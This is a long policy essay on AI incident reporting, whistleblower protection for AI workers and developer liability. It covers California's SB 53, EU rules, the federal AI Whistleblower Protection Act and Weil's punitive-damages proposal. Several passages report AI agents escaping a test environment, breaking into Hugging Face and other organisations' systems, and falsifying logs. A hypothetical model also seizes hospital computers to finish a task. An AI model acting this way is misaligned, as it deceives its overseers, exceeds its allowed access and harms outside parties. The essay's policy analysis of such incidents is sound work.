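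The July 2025 text would have made this simpler. Its deception class did not depend on catastrophic risk, so the falsified logs would probably have been enough. Its loss-of-control class also included financial or property damage, and Hugging Face bore the cost of dealing with the intrusion.

It is also unclear whether EU rules required a report. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. But OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

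### Why near-misses matter

The catastrophic-risk camp lost most of what it wanted from incident reporting because of the harm requirements. Wrongful arrests are terrible, but researchers can learn from those that have already happened. They can't wait to learn from an engineered pandemic or an escaped superhuman system, because even one might be catastrophic. Near-misses are almost the only data available before such a disaster.

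If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the enacted text does not require the developer to tell California until somebody is hurt, and by then the thieves could have made any number of further copies.

A close call like the United crew's preceded the Hugging Face breach. Snow told the Assembly that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. Mission Local dates the first signs to May. If a law had required developers to report near-misses, an official, and possibly other developers, might have learned of those signs before the models reached an outside company.

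Later events show how useful shared reports can be. Anthropic's witness at the hearing said that after OpenAI published its account, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. An outside partner's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records a fourth case in September and further incidents disclosed by Google and OpenAI, some involving American and Australian government websites.

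Companies have reasonable objections to reporting near-misses. Models often behave oddly, and a small state office could receive more trivial reports than it can handle. A developer that must report every alarming test result also has a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena proposed solutions to both problems. Developers could report less urgent events periodically or in aggregate, with a fuller account if officials ask for it, and the law could set a minimum standard of testing so that companies couldn't avoid reporting by skipping tests. They would also let regulators adjust the list of reportable events as they learn which ones matter.

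A harm test also does not make the company's task easy, because the company must still decide what "loss of control" means.

### Deadlines and contents

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours for ordinary reports.

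The 24-hour rule is weaker than it looks because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, most of which involve an injury or worse. If a developer discovers that a terrorist group has its model's weights, but nobody has been hurt yet, the rule probably does not apply, even though the danger is obvious.

A report can be very short. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer could complete the form without answering any of the questions Arnold and Llerena raised after the Hugging Face breach: how secure the test environment had been, how long OpenAI took to notice the intrusion, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

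Members of the public can also file reports, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. Few outsiders would know that a model had deceived its developer.

### Who gets to read the reports?

Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The Office or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

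The usual argument for keeping reports secret is that people are more candid when a report cannot embarrass them or be used to sue them. This applies to some extent even where reporting is compulsory, because a company still decides how much detail to give and how to treat a doubtful case. Some details, such as how a model broke out of its test environment, are also as risky to circulate as a working jailbreak.

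Aviation supports California's approach less than it first appears to. Its confidential system hides who made the mistake but publishes much of what happened, so that other pilots can learn from it. California withholds both, apart from the yearly summary. That summary may contain little detail because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If the Office reviews two incidents in a year, almost any useful description would reveal which companies were involved.

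Secrecy is a bigger problem for the ethics camp than for the catastrophic-risk camp. A man in Williams's position needs to know that software picked him out so that his lawyer can challenge the match. Researchers who want to know whether such errors fall mostly on Black people need individual cases to count and compare. A confidential report to the government gives neither of them this information, even if officials act on it.

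Catastrophic-risk researchers also lose outside scrutiny when reports are confidential. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that outside experts, including staff at rival companies, had raised many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach, and could do so only because the discussion was public. Arnold and Llerena still wanted firm rules on confidentiality. Most of the disagreement would disappear if the law treated different readers differently, as cybersecurity law does. Officials could receive the full report at once, victims a direct notice, and the public a later description of the failure that leaves out the method of attack. SB 53 provides only for reports to officials, and it did not require OpenAI to notify Hugging Face.

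### What companies have filed and published

The public cannot be sure whether any developer has filed a critical safety incident report. In August, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. Snow described working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents but did not identify any filing. He also acknowledged that the state had learned of the summer's incidents from voluntary disclosures. The first yearly report is not due until 2027.

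The voluntary disclosures have been substantial, but the companies chose what went into them. According to Mission Local, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the security failures. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for. Voluntary disclosure also puts companies at a disadvantage, because it attracts scrutiny that silent rivals avoid.

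Several parties now want a stronger law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to that effect, AB 1. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer and cut the normal deadline to 24 hours, or one hour where lives are at imminent risk. The Office could also issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. The bill applies only to frontier developers, so it would still not cover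 Williams's arrest.

### How far the camps agree

Almost all AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates say they support incident reporting. Arnold and Toner list incident tracking as common ground, and the Future of Life Institute used a wrongful arrest as its example of an incident in 2023.

The two camps agree only weakly on how to design incident reporting, though the obstacles are practical. The European definition covers both discrimination and disasters, but it omits most near-misses because it requires a harmful result. SB 53 also omits most near-misses, along with nearly all of the ethics camp's cases. Only the public databases cover everything that both camps care about, but their operators cannot compel anyone to report. A law could combine the European clause on fundamental rights with California's July 2025 text, and neither camp would have an obvious reason to object to the other's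 half. The camps would still have to negotiate over how much to publish.

Events in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence that the two sides share priorities. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an investigation of the breach and binding rules for frontier developers. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and Encode, from the catastrophic-risk side, and Humane Intelligence, from the ethics side. Civil rights groups such as the Black Voters Matter Fund also signed, although the incident had harmed a technology company and had nothing to do with discrimination. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League did not sign. There is less evidence of catastrophic-risk groups pushing for reports of the harms that ethics advocates prioritize. Encode and the Secure AI Project are co-sponsoring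 AB 1, but the bill's published summary proposes no duty to report wrongful arrests or discriminatory decisions.

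## Which warnings from AI workers should the law protect?

OpenAI noticed odd behaviour from its agents weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and no American law clearly obliged the company to tell anyone. An employee could have told an official. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered a hypothetical employee who did so in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, and found it unclear whether the law would have protected that person from retaliation. Most American whistleblower law covers people who report illegal conduct, and running a risky model in a badly sealed test environment may be legal.

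### Dangers that are legal

The United States has no single whistleblower statute. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if it is legal, but workers at private companies depend on a mix of federal and state laws. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, employees of publicly traded companies can report securities fraud, shareholder fraud and violations of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. California's general statute protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. New York is the main exception among the states because its law also covers substantial and specific dangers.

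Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give an example of a gap in California's general whistleblower statute. A company's own tests show that its new model, after a little jailbreaking, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cost tens of millions of dollars and cripple critical infrastructure. In its hurry, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could bypass, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. An employee who confidentially tells a government agency before any disaster occurs cannot be sure that the company has done anything illegal, or therefore that the statute protects them, even though a creative prosecutor might find a crime after a disaster.

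This gap mainly affects the catastrophic-risk camp. Discrimination in hiring or lending is already illegal, so an engineer who reports it can often rely on a general statute. The workers the ethics camp worries about have had more trouble with contracts that forbid them to speak and with not being classed as employees.

### Gebru at Google, Kokotajlo at OpenAI

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in a dispute over the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Managers had told her to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She says the company fired her. Shortly before, she had asked publicly whether anyone was working on something like whistleblower protection for AI ethics researchers. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's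 other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

Tech workers close to the ethics camp were already campaigning against the contracts that kept such disputes quiet. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, helped organise the 2018 walkout at Google, whose demands included an end to forced arbitration, in which employees must take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google dropped the requirement for its employees the next year. In 2020 Ifeoma Ozoma broke a non-disclosure agreement to accuse Pinterest of race and sex discrimination, and then helped to write California's Silenced No More Act. Since 2022 that law has stopped employers from using settlements and severance agreements to silence workers about unlawful workplace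 harassment and discrimination. Because it concerns the treatment of staff, it does little for an engineer who wants to talk about how the company's software affects people outside the company.

The catastrophic-risk camp's best-known case came in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. According to Bullock and Arnold, the promise would have covered criticism based on public facts as well as secrets. After press coverage in May, OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce such terms.

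In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Most of the signatories were worried about loss of control, but the letter's list of dangers began with the entrenchment of existing inequalities, and Gebru could have agreed with most of the letter.

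Critics of OpenAI's contracts also gained an unusual ally in Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has written whistleblower laws since the 1980s. He obtained a letter in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using illegal agreements. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the agreements allegedly required staff to get approval before telling federal authorities anything, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI says it has since corrected them.

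### The federal bill

Senator Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum for computing power and applies to both the development and use of AI, so both a researcher at Anthropic and a bank's programmer could rely on it. Its definition of AI is very broad, though one clause excludes common products that merely contain AI, such as word processors.

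The bill protects three kinds of warning:

- a violation of any federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system.

The bill protects a worker who reasonably believes her warning, even if it turns out to be wrong. She can take the warning to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, or to a superior or colleague who has the authority to act on it. She can also testify or help with an official investigation. The bill has no provision for warnings to journalists, campaign groups or the public.

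A worker whose employer punishes her for a warning can complain to the Department of Labor. After 180 days without a final decision, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She needs to show only that the warning contributed to her punishment, and the employer must then prove that it would have punished her anyway. This burden of proof matters in cases like that of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in that position can prove the employer's real motive.

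A worker who wins her case gets her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. But much of an AI engineer's income is equity, and courts have not settled whether lost pay includes shares that an employee had yet to earn. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic makes about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. That leaves roughly $240,000 to $312,000 in cash. If a court counted only cash, double pay for a lost year would be between $480,000 and $624,000, about what the engineer would have earned anyway.

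Finally, no contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot force a worker into arbitration before she seeks relief. This resolves the problem of non-disclosure agreements only for reports to the government, although Bullock and Arnold thought it clearly resolved the problem. The clause protects only the rights the bill creates, and these do not include a right to speak in public, the right Kokotajlo refused to sell. A company could apparently still pay departing staff not to criticise it in the press.

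The bill would also have done little for Gebru. It does not protect publishing a paper, and it would have protected her objections to managers only if she reasonably believed that Google was breaking federal law or ignoring a specific danger.

### No vote in the Senate

The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee the day Grassley introduced it. A year later, BillTrack50 listed no further action, although a seventh senator had joined as a sponsor. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House.

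Supporters then tried the annual defence bill, which attracts proposals that have stalled elsewhere because Congress passes it every year. On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted an amendment with nearly identical protections. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among well over 200 amendments from that day. It was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators could call it up later but had not agreed to it. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A later text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. As of that date, neither the supporters' original bill nor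 the amendment had given AI workers any new federal rights.

Obernolte's office has also published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which has its own whistleblower provisions in a part about frontier AI. Sayidali and colleagues preferred Grassley's bill and called it the most robust that anyone had drafted.

### Who counts as a whistleblower under SB 53

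California passed a much narrower law, SB 53, which protects a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A covered employee may warn the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee who has the power to investigate.

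The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 narrowly defines it, or that the company has violated SB 53. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical cyberattacks, which cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, would fall far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The law might still protect the employee if the company's public account of its tests was false enough to break SB 53's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

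SB 53 goes further than the federal bill in some ways. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the warnings the office receives. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so it protects workers who report a breach of one. Luskin wanted the federal bill to cover breaches of internal safety rules too, and cited OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o as an example.

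The job requirement is hard to defend even for someone who cares only about catastrophes. A product engineer who happens to find falsified safety logs has the kind of information the law is meant to bring to light, but the law doesn't protect her because assessing catastrophic risk is not her job. She would have to rely on California's general statute and argue that falsifying the logs broke a law.

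### A researcher, a data labeller and an engineer

Suppose that three people each warn a government official about their company.

A safety researcher at a frontier developer finds that a new model can plan serious cyberattacks, and thinks the safeguards are weak. A data labeller sorts violent text for a firm that supplies training data to the same developer. The firm calls her an independent contractor, and she reasonably believes it does so to avoid paying the federal minimum wage. An engineer at a software company finds that its recruitment program rejects qualified Black applicants more often than white ones.

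| Worker | Federal bill | SB 53 | California's general statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Probably protected | Protected if the danger is catastrophic or the company has violated SB 53 | Protected only if she reasonably suspects a breach of law |
| Data labeller | Protected against the firm that pays her | Not protected | Protected only if she is legally an employee |
| Engineer who finds racial bias | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of federal law | Not protected | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of law |

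The researcher has a strong case under the federal bill, but her employer has a defence. It added safeguards, so it can argue that it responded "appropriately" to the danger. The bill makes the worker prove both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. No other federal whistleblower law has the second requirement, and Gitau and colleagues strongly recommend deleting it.

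The bill covers "any violation of Federal law" committed during the development of AI, so it would protect the labeller if she complained that people who prepare training data were underpaid. It would protect her less if she reported that months of reading about torture had made her and her colleagues ill, because a danger to a firm's own workers is not obviously a danger to public health. If the developer quietly asked the labelling firm to take her off the project, she would have a claim against the firm but probably not against the developer, since only someone who pays a worker counts as her employer. Many labellers work in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where American employment laws seldom apply unless Congress says so.

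In California, the engineer needs the new federal bill least, because the state's general statute already covers reports of illegal discrimination. The bill would also let her bring a federal claim with double pay. It would not help her much if the bias were legal. An algorithm that sends too few Black patients for treatment might count as a danger to public health, but a chatbot that gives Black users worse career advice almost certainly would not.

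### The 22 groups

In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote to the chair of the Senate committee in support of Grassley's bill. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley published the names, which fall into these groups:

| Kind of organisation | Signers |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk camp | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project |
| AI ethics camp or close to it | Center for Democracy & Technology, National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA |
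| Whistleblower support and anti-fraud | National Whistleblower Center, Government Accountability Project, Psst.org, The Signals Network, The Anti-Fraud Coalition |
| Young people and online harm | Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us Coalition, National Decency Coalition, NoSo November, Young People's Alliance |
| Consumers and technology companies' power | Center for Humane Technology, Demand Progress, National Consumers League, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
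| Hard to place | CoFund |

Sorting these organisations into camps involves some judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation also works on present harms, and the National Employment Law Project and Working Partnerships USA are workers' rights organisations that began working on AI because employers had started using it. A stricter definition of the ethics camp would leave only the Center for Democracy & Technology in it.

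Even on the generous count, only six of the 22 signers come from the two camps, so the letter is better evidence that whistleblower protection is popular among advocacy groups than that the camps made a bargain. The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League did not sign, and neither did the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety.

The bill's first endorsers were less balanced. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists three whistleblower and anti-fraud organisations and three groups from the catastrophic-risk side: Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy. Encode's spokesman said that the bill would bring "legitimate national security concerns" to regulators. The letter that followed about a week later also mentioned "ethical lapses" and harm to young people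 online, which probably made it easier for a civil liberties organisation to sign.

### What critics want to add

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who work for two organisations concerned with advanced AI, thought the bill got most things right but missed some of the pressures that keep AI workers quiet. Their July 2026 analysis, written with Mark Gitau, sets out the amendments they want.

The bill would probably not protect a METR researcher who tests models inside Anthropic if Anthropic retaliated against her, because she is METR's employee and Anthropic does not pay METR. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They note that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints by 2010, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company,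 and Congress had to amend the law.

They would also protect reports about breaches of state AI law. States have legislated faster than Congress, and under the current text a researcher who told a federal official that her company had violated SB 53 might have no federal protection. This amendment would help the ethics camp at least as much as the catastrophic-risk camp, since Colorado and other states have written rules on discrimination by automated systems.

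Other amendments address threats a company can make before a worker reports anything. Many AI researchers are in the country on visas that depend on their employer, so they could have to leave if they are dismissed. Gitau and colleagues would treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and let the worker stay while her complaint is pending. They would count unearned equity as lost pay, partly because a $600,000 payout is small for a company that spends $6 billion a year on shares for its staff. They would also make it illegal to *impose* a contract that appears to forbid protected reports, as the securities regulator's rules already do. Employees who don't know that such a contract is unenforceable may still be afraid to break it.

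They also proposed fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. AI companies often take in more than $5 billion a year, so a small fixed fine would not deter them.

The most ambitious amendment from Gitau and colleagues would protect some workers who go public. It would cover those who had reported through official channels and received no adequate response, and those who reasonably believed that the channels were futile or that the danger was serious and imminent. Classified information would stay excluded. The European Union already protects public disclosures on similar conditions, but Gitau and colleagues admit that the idea has no precedent in American law.

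### The case for a narrower law

A few pages of notes on an AI company's training methods could be worth a great deal to a rival. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, warned that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand such secrets to competitors. They thought the bill avoided this by protecting only reports made to officials or inside the company. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so a company could still argue that an employee who copied files on her way out had stolen them. That argument could seriously hinder honest whistleblowers, as Mitchell's dismissal suggests, because a warning without documents is easy to ignore.

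The objection is strongest when workers go public. Journalists cannot be expected to judge which details of a security flaw would help a thief, and the catastrophic-risk camp worries about this as it does about published jailbreaks. But the "Right to Warn" signatories, most of whom came from that camp, asked that workers be allowed to go public as a last resort, provided they avoided releasing confidential information unnecessarily. For the ethics camp, publicity is often the main way to get a company to change. A clause that protected public reports of risks but excluded technical instructions might satisfy both camps.

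A second objection is that if the law protected every sincere worry about the future, an employee who expected to lose her job could send a vague warning about superintelligence and then accuse her employer of retaliation. The words "substantial and specific" are meant to prevent this. Bullock and Arnold expect that "highly speculative" fears will not qualify, "for better or worse". That would exclude some of the catastrophic-risk camp's most characteristic warnings, such as a researcher's belief that the model after next will be impossible to control. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe to happen before federal employees can use the same standard. A researcher with test results should therefore have a stronger claim than one with only a forecast.

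One of the amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose would make the problem of weak claims somewhat worse. Courts would presume retaliation if an employer punished a worker within 90 days of a warning, as they already do in California for some complaints. The employer could rebut the presumption, but an employee who was performing badly would have some reason to look for a danger to report.

Companies might also become less open with outsiders. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* raised this concern about a separate Pentagon proposal, predicting that contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models if they faced broad reporting rules and whistleblower protections. The concern applies less to Grassley's bill, which does not require reporting. It is a stronger objection to protecting outside evaluators, because AI companies give evaluators access voluntarily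 and could stop. One answer may be to require access, which both camps already want for audits.

Industry has mostly not raised these objections itself. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial opposition to the bill in mid-2025, and even some commentators who dislike AI regulation had praised the whistleblower provisions in SB 53. Such a law requires nothing of a company that doesn't retaliate against whistleblowers.

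### A bill that both camps could use

Both camps agree on whistleblower protection in name. Researchers from each have lost jobs or risked large sums of money for speaking out, and both camps have campaigned against the contracts that made speaking out harder.

The two camps are closer to agreeing on design here than on audits, disclosure or incident reports. Those measures need separate rules for discrimination and for disasters, whereas Grassley's bill can protect both kinds of warning with the same short text. Its phrase "any violation of Federal law" covers most of what ethics researchers report, and "substantial and specific danger" covers most of what safety researchers report. The bill also covers contractors, whom the ethics camp especially needs. SB 53 is a worse model because it leaves out the labeller and the engineer entirely, as well as many people at frontier companies who might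 witness something dangerous.

The evidence that the two camps share priorities is mixed. The Center for Democracy & Technology and two workers' rights groups backed a federal bill whose most important innovation, the danger standard, mainly helps people who fear catastrophes. But signing a letter of support took little effort, and the bill also offered something to their own side. In California, Encode and the Secure AI Project kept sponsoring SB 53 after legislators removed contractors from it. They may have had no better bill available, but data labellers were among the workers left out.

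## When should an AI developer be liable for harm?

Protecting whistleblowers helps only if somebody speaks up in time. When nobody does, liability law determines whether the company that built a harmful system has to pay for the damage. The prospect of paying also gives the company a reason to be careful.

Most of the relevant law is tort law, which lets people sue over an injury even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. In the United States, judges have developed most of it state by state, and it already applies to AI companies. Both camps think it is too lenient on developers, but they are concerned about different victims.

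### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence law, a company must pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes explain "reasonable" by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Under this test, a precaution that removes a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million accident is worth $100,000. A company would be careless not to take it for $50,000, but if it cost $150,000, the company would owe nothing for going without it, even if the accident happened.

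Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if the company was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite. The tiger's owner has to pay for a bitten hand no matter how good the fence was. Courts reserve this rule for uncommon activities that endanger other people even when done carefully, and Weil thinks developing frontier AI is one of them.

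The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when nobody knows what precautions a careful developer would take. A victim who sues for negligence has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. No known technique reliably makes a frontier model safe, so a developer that used every known safety technique, and has a favourable audit to prove it, may have a complete defence. Strict liability gives the same developer a reason to look for better techniques, or to hold back a model it doesn't understand.

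Product liability applies to companies that sell defective goods. A product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, its design is unsafe, or the maker failed to warn about a danger. The maker is liable for a manufacturing error no matter how careful it was. For an unsafe design, many American courts also expect the victim to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which brings back much of the argument about whether the maker was careful enough. A parent whose child died after talking to a chatbot can point to a filter that would have ended the conversation, but someone hurt by a model that escaped its developer's control might have no safer design to point to. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

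### Why AI cases are hard to win

A victim has to prove that the system caused the harm, and the company usually holds the evidence. A job applicant rarely knows which program scored her. In a suicide case, the company can blame an illness or trouble at home. Courts also traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, so someone else's negligence did not count as its cause.

The victim also has to choose whom to sue. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match, sued the city rather than the software's maker. Detroit settled for $300,000 in 2024. Holding the city responsible may have been fair, since its police made the arrest, but the settlement gave the maker little reason to improve its software.

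A case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, tests the other approach. Derek Mobley says the company's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. Workday answered that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

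AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make this even harder. Hacking laws mostly target people who mean to break in, and nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for such cases, and that few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself in California by arguing that the system acted autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

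Finally, a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $10 billion might release a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm, the chance multiplied by the cost, is $1 million. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10,000. A purely selfish developer would therefore refuse to spend $20,000 to remove the danger.

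### The ethics camp's version

Campaigners against biased systems want people to be able to sue over discrimination without proving intent. American law already allows such claims, called disparate-impact claims, in employment and some other fields. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop giving them priority, which makes a person's own right to sue more important.

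The camp also wants developers to share responsibility with their customers. In a 2023 brief on general-purpose AI, the AI Now Institute warned against letting developers disclaim responsibility in their standard terms. In August 2025, Colorado's legislature considered making developers and users of decision software jointly liable for discrimination, which would have let a victim collect full damages from either. The technology industry objected, negotiations collapsed, and legislators postponed the state's existing AI law instead.

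The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, was meant to make it easier for victims to prove their claims. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's behavior, unless the company proved otherwise. The proposal was modest, because victims would still have had to establish fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

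The EU has passed a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes producers strictly liable for defects. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, so a family whose son died after using a defective chatbot should find it easier to sue in Europe. It does not cover discrimination, so a woman refused a loan by biased software has to rely on the older discrimination laws.

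### Weil's proposal for near-catastrophes

Gabriel Weil, introduced as a climate law specialist in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), has made the fullest liability proposal from the catastrophic-risk side. It works a little like a carbon tax, because it charges companies for dangers they impose on everyone else. According to his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the two main faults of current American law are that victims must prove negligence and that courts can rarely award punitive damages. Courts normally reserve these damages, which are paid on top of compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct.

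Strict liability would fix the first problem. The second matters because most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate, as Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He wants courts to make developers pay for that harm in advance, whenever they cause a smaller accident that could have been far worse.

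Take the developer worth $10 billion again. The danger that its model poses has an expected cost of

1/1,000,000 × $1 trillion = $1 million

Now suppose the same fault in the model also creates a 1 per cent chance of a smaller accident. The model might seize control of a hospital's computers to finish a task, for instance, and do $5 million of damage before the staff shut it down. If that happens, the developer compensates the hospital, and the court adds punitive damages of

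$1 million ÷ 1% = $100 million

The developer has a 1 per cent chance of paying $100 million, so its expected costs rise by $1 million, the amount previously missing from its calculations.

Suppose a $600,000 precaution would remove both risks. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer would not buy it, because it would save only an expected $50,000 in compensation to the hospital and the $10,000 the developer stood to lose in the disaster. With the punitive damages, the precaution would save the developer about $1.06 million, so it would be worth buying.

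The precaution in this example reduces both risks, but many would not. A $200,000 filter for hospital systems might cut the chance of the smaller accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and leave the trillion-dollar risk untouched. It would still save the developer about $900,000 in expected punitive damages, and the public would lose a useful warning. When a reader raised this problem in the discussion of Weil's summary, Weil agreed that it was real and said the formula should give great weight to how closely the accident and the uninsurable risk are correlated. An accident that a narrow filter could have prevented would then lead to a much smaller award than one that revealed a deep fault in the model.

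### Can courts price a disaster that did not happen?

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and a jury would have little better to use. Punitive damages would come to $1 billion if jurors thought the true chance was one in 100,000, but only $10 million if they thought it was one in ten million. Each side would hire experts, who could disagree about the chance even if all of them were competent and sincere.

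Defenders of the scheme can reply that ordinary law also relies on a number, zero, and that zero is certainly wrong. That is a good argument for charging something, but a weaker one for letting a jury choose between $10 million and $1 billion after two weeks of testimony. A legislature could instead publish a schedule of awards for different kinds of accident, which would be cruder but would let developers and their insurers plan.

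American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be acceptable, and in the hospital example they are 20 times as large. A statute could drop the requirement of malice but could not overrule the Court. The Court has never considered an award meant to reflect a catastrophe that did not occur.

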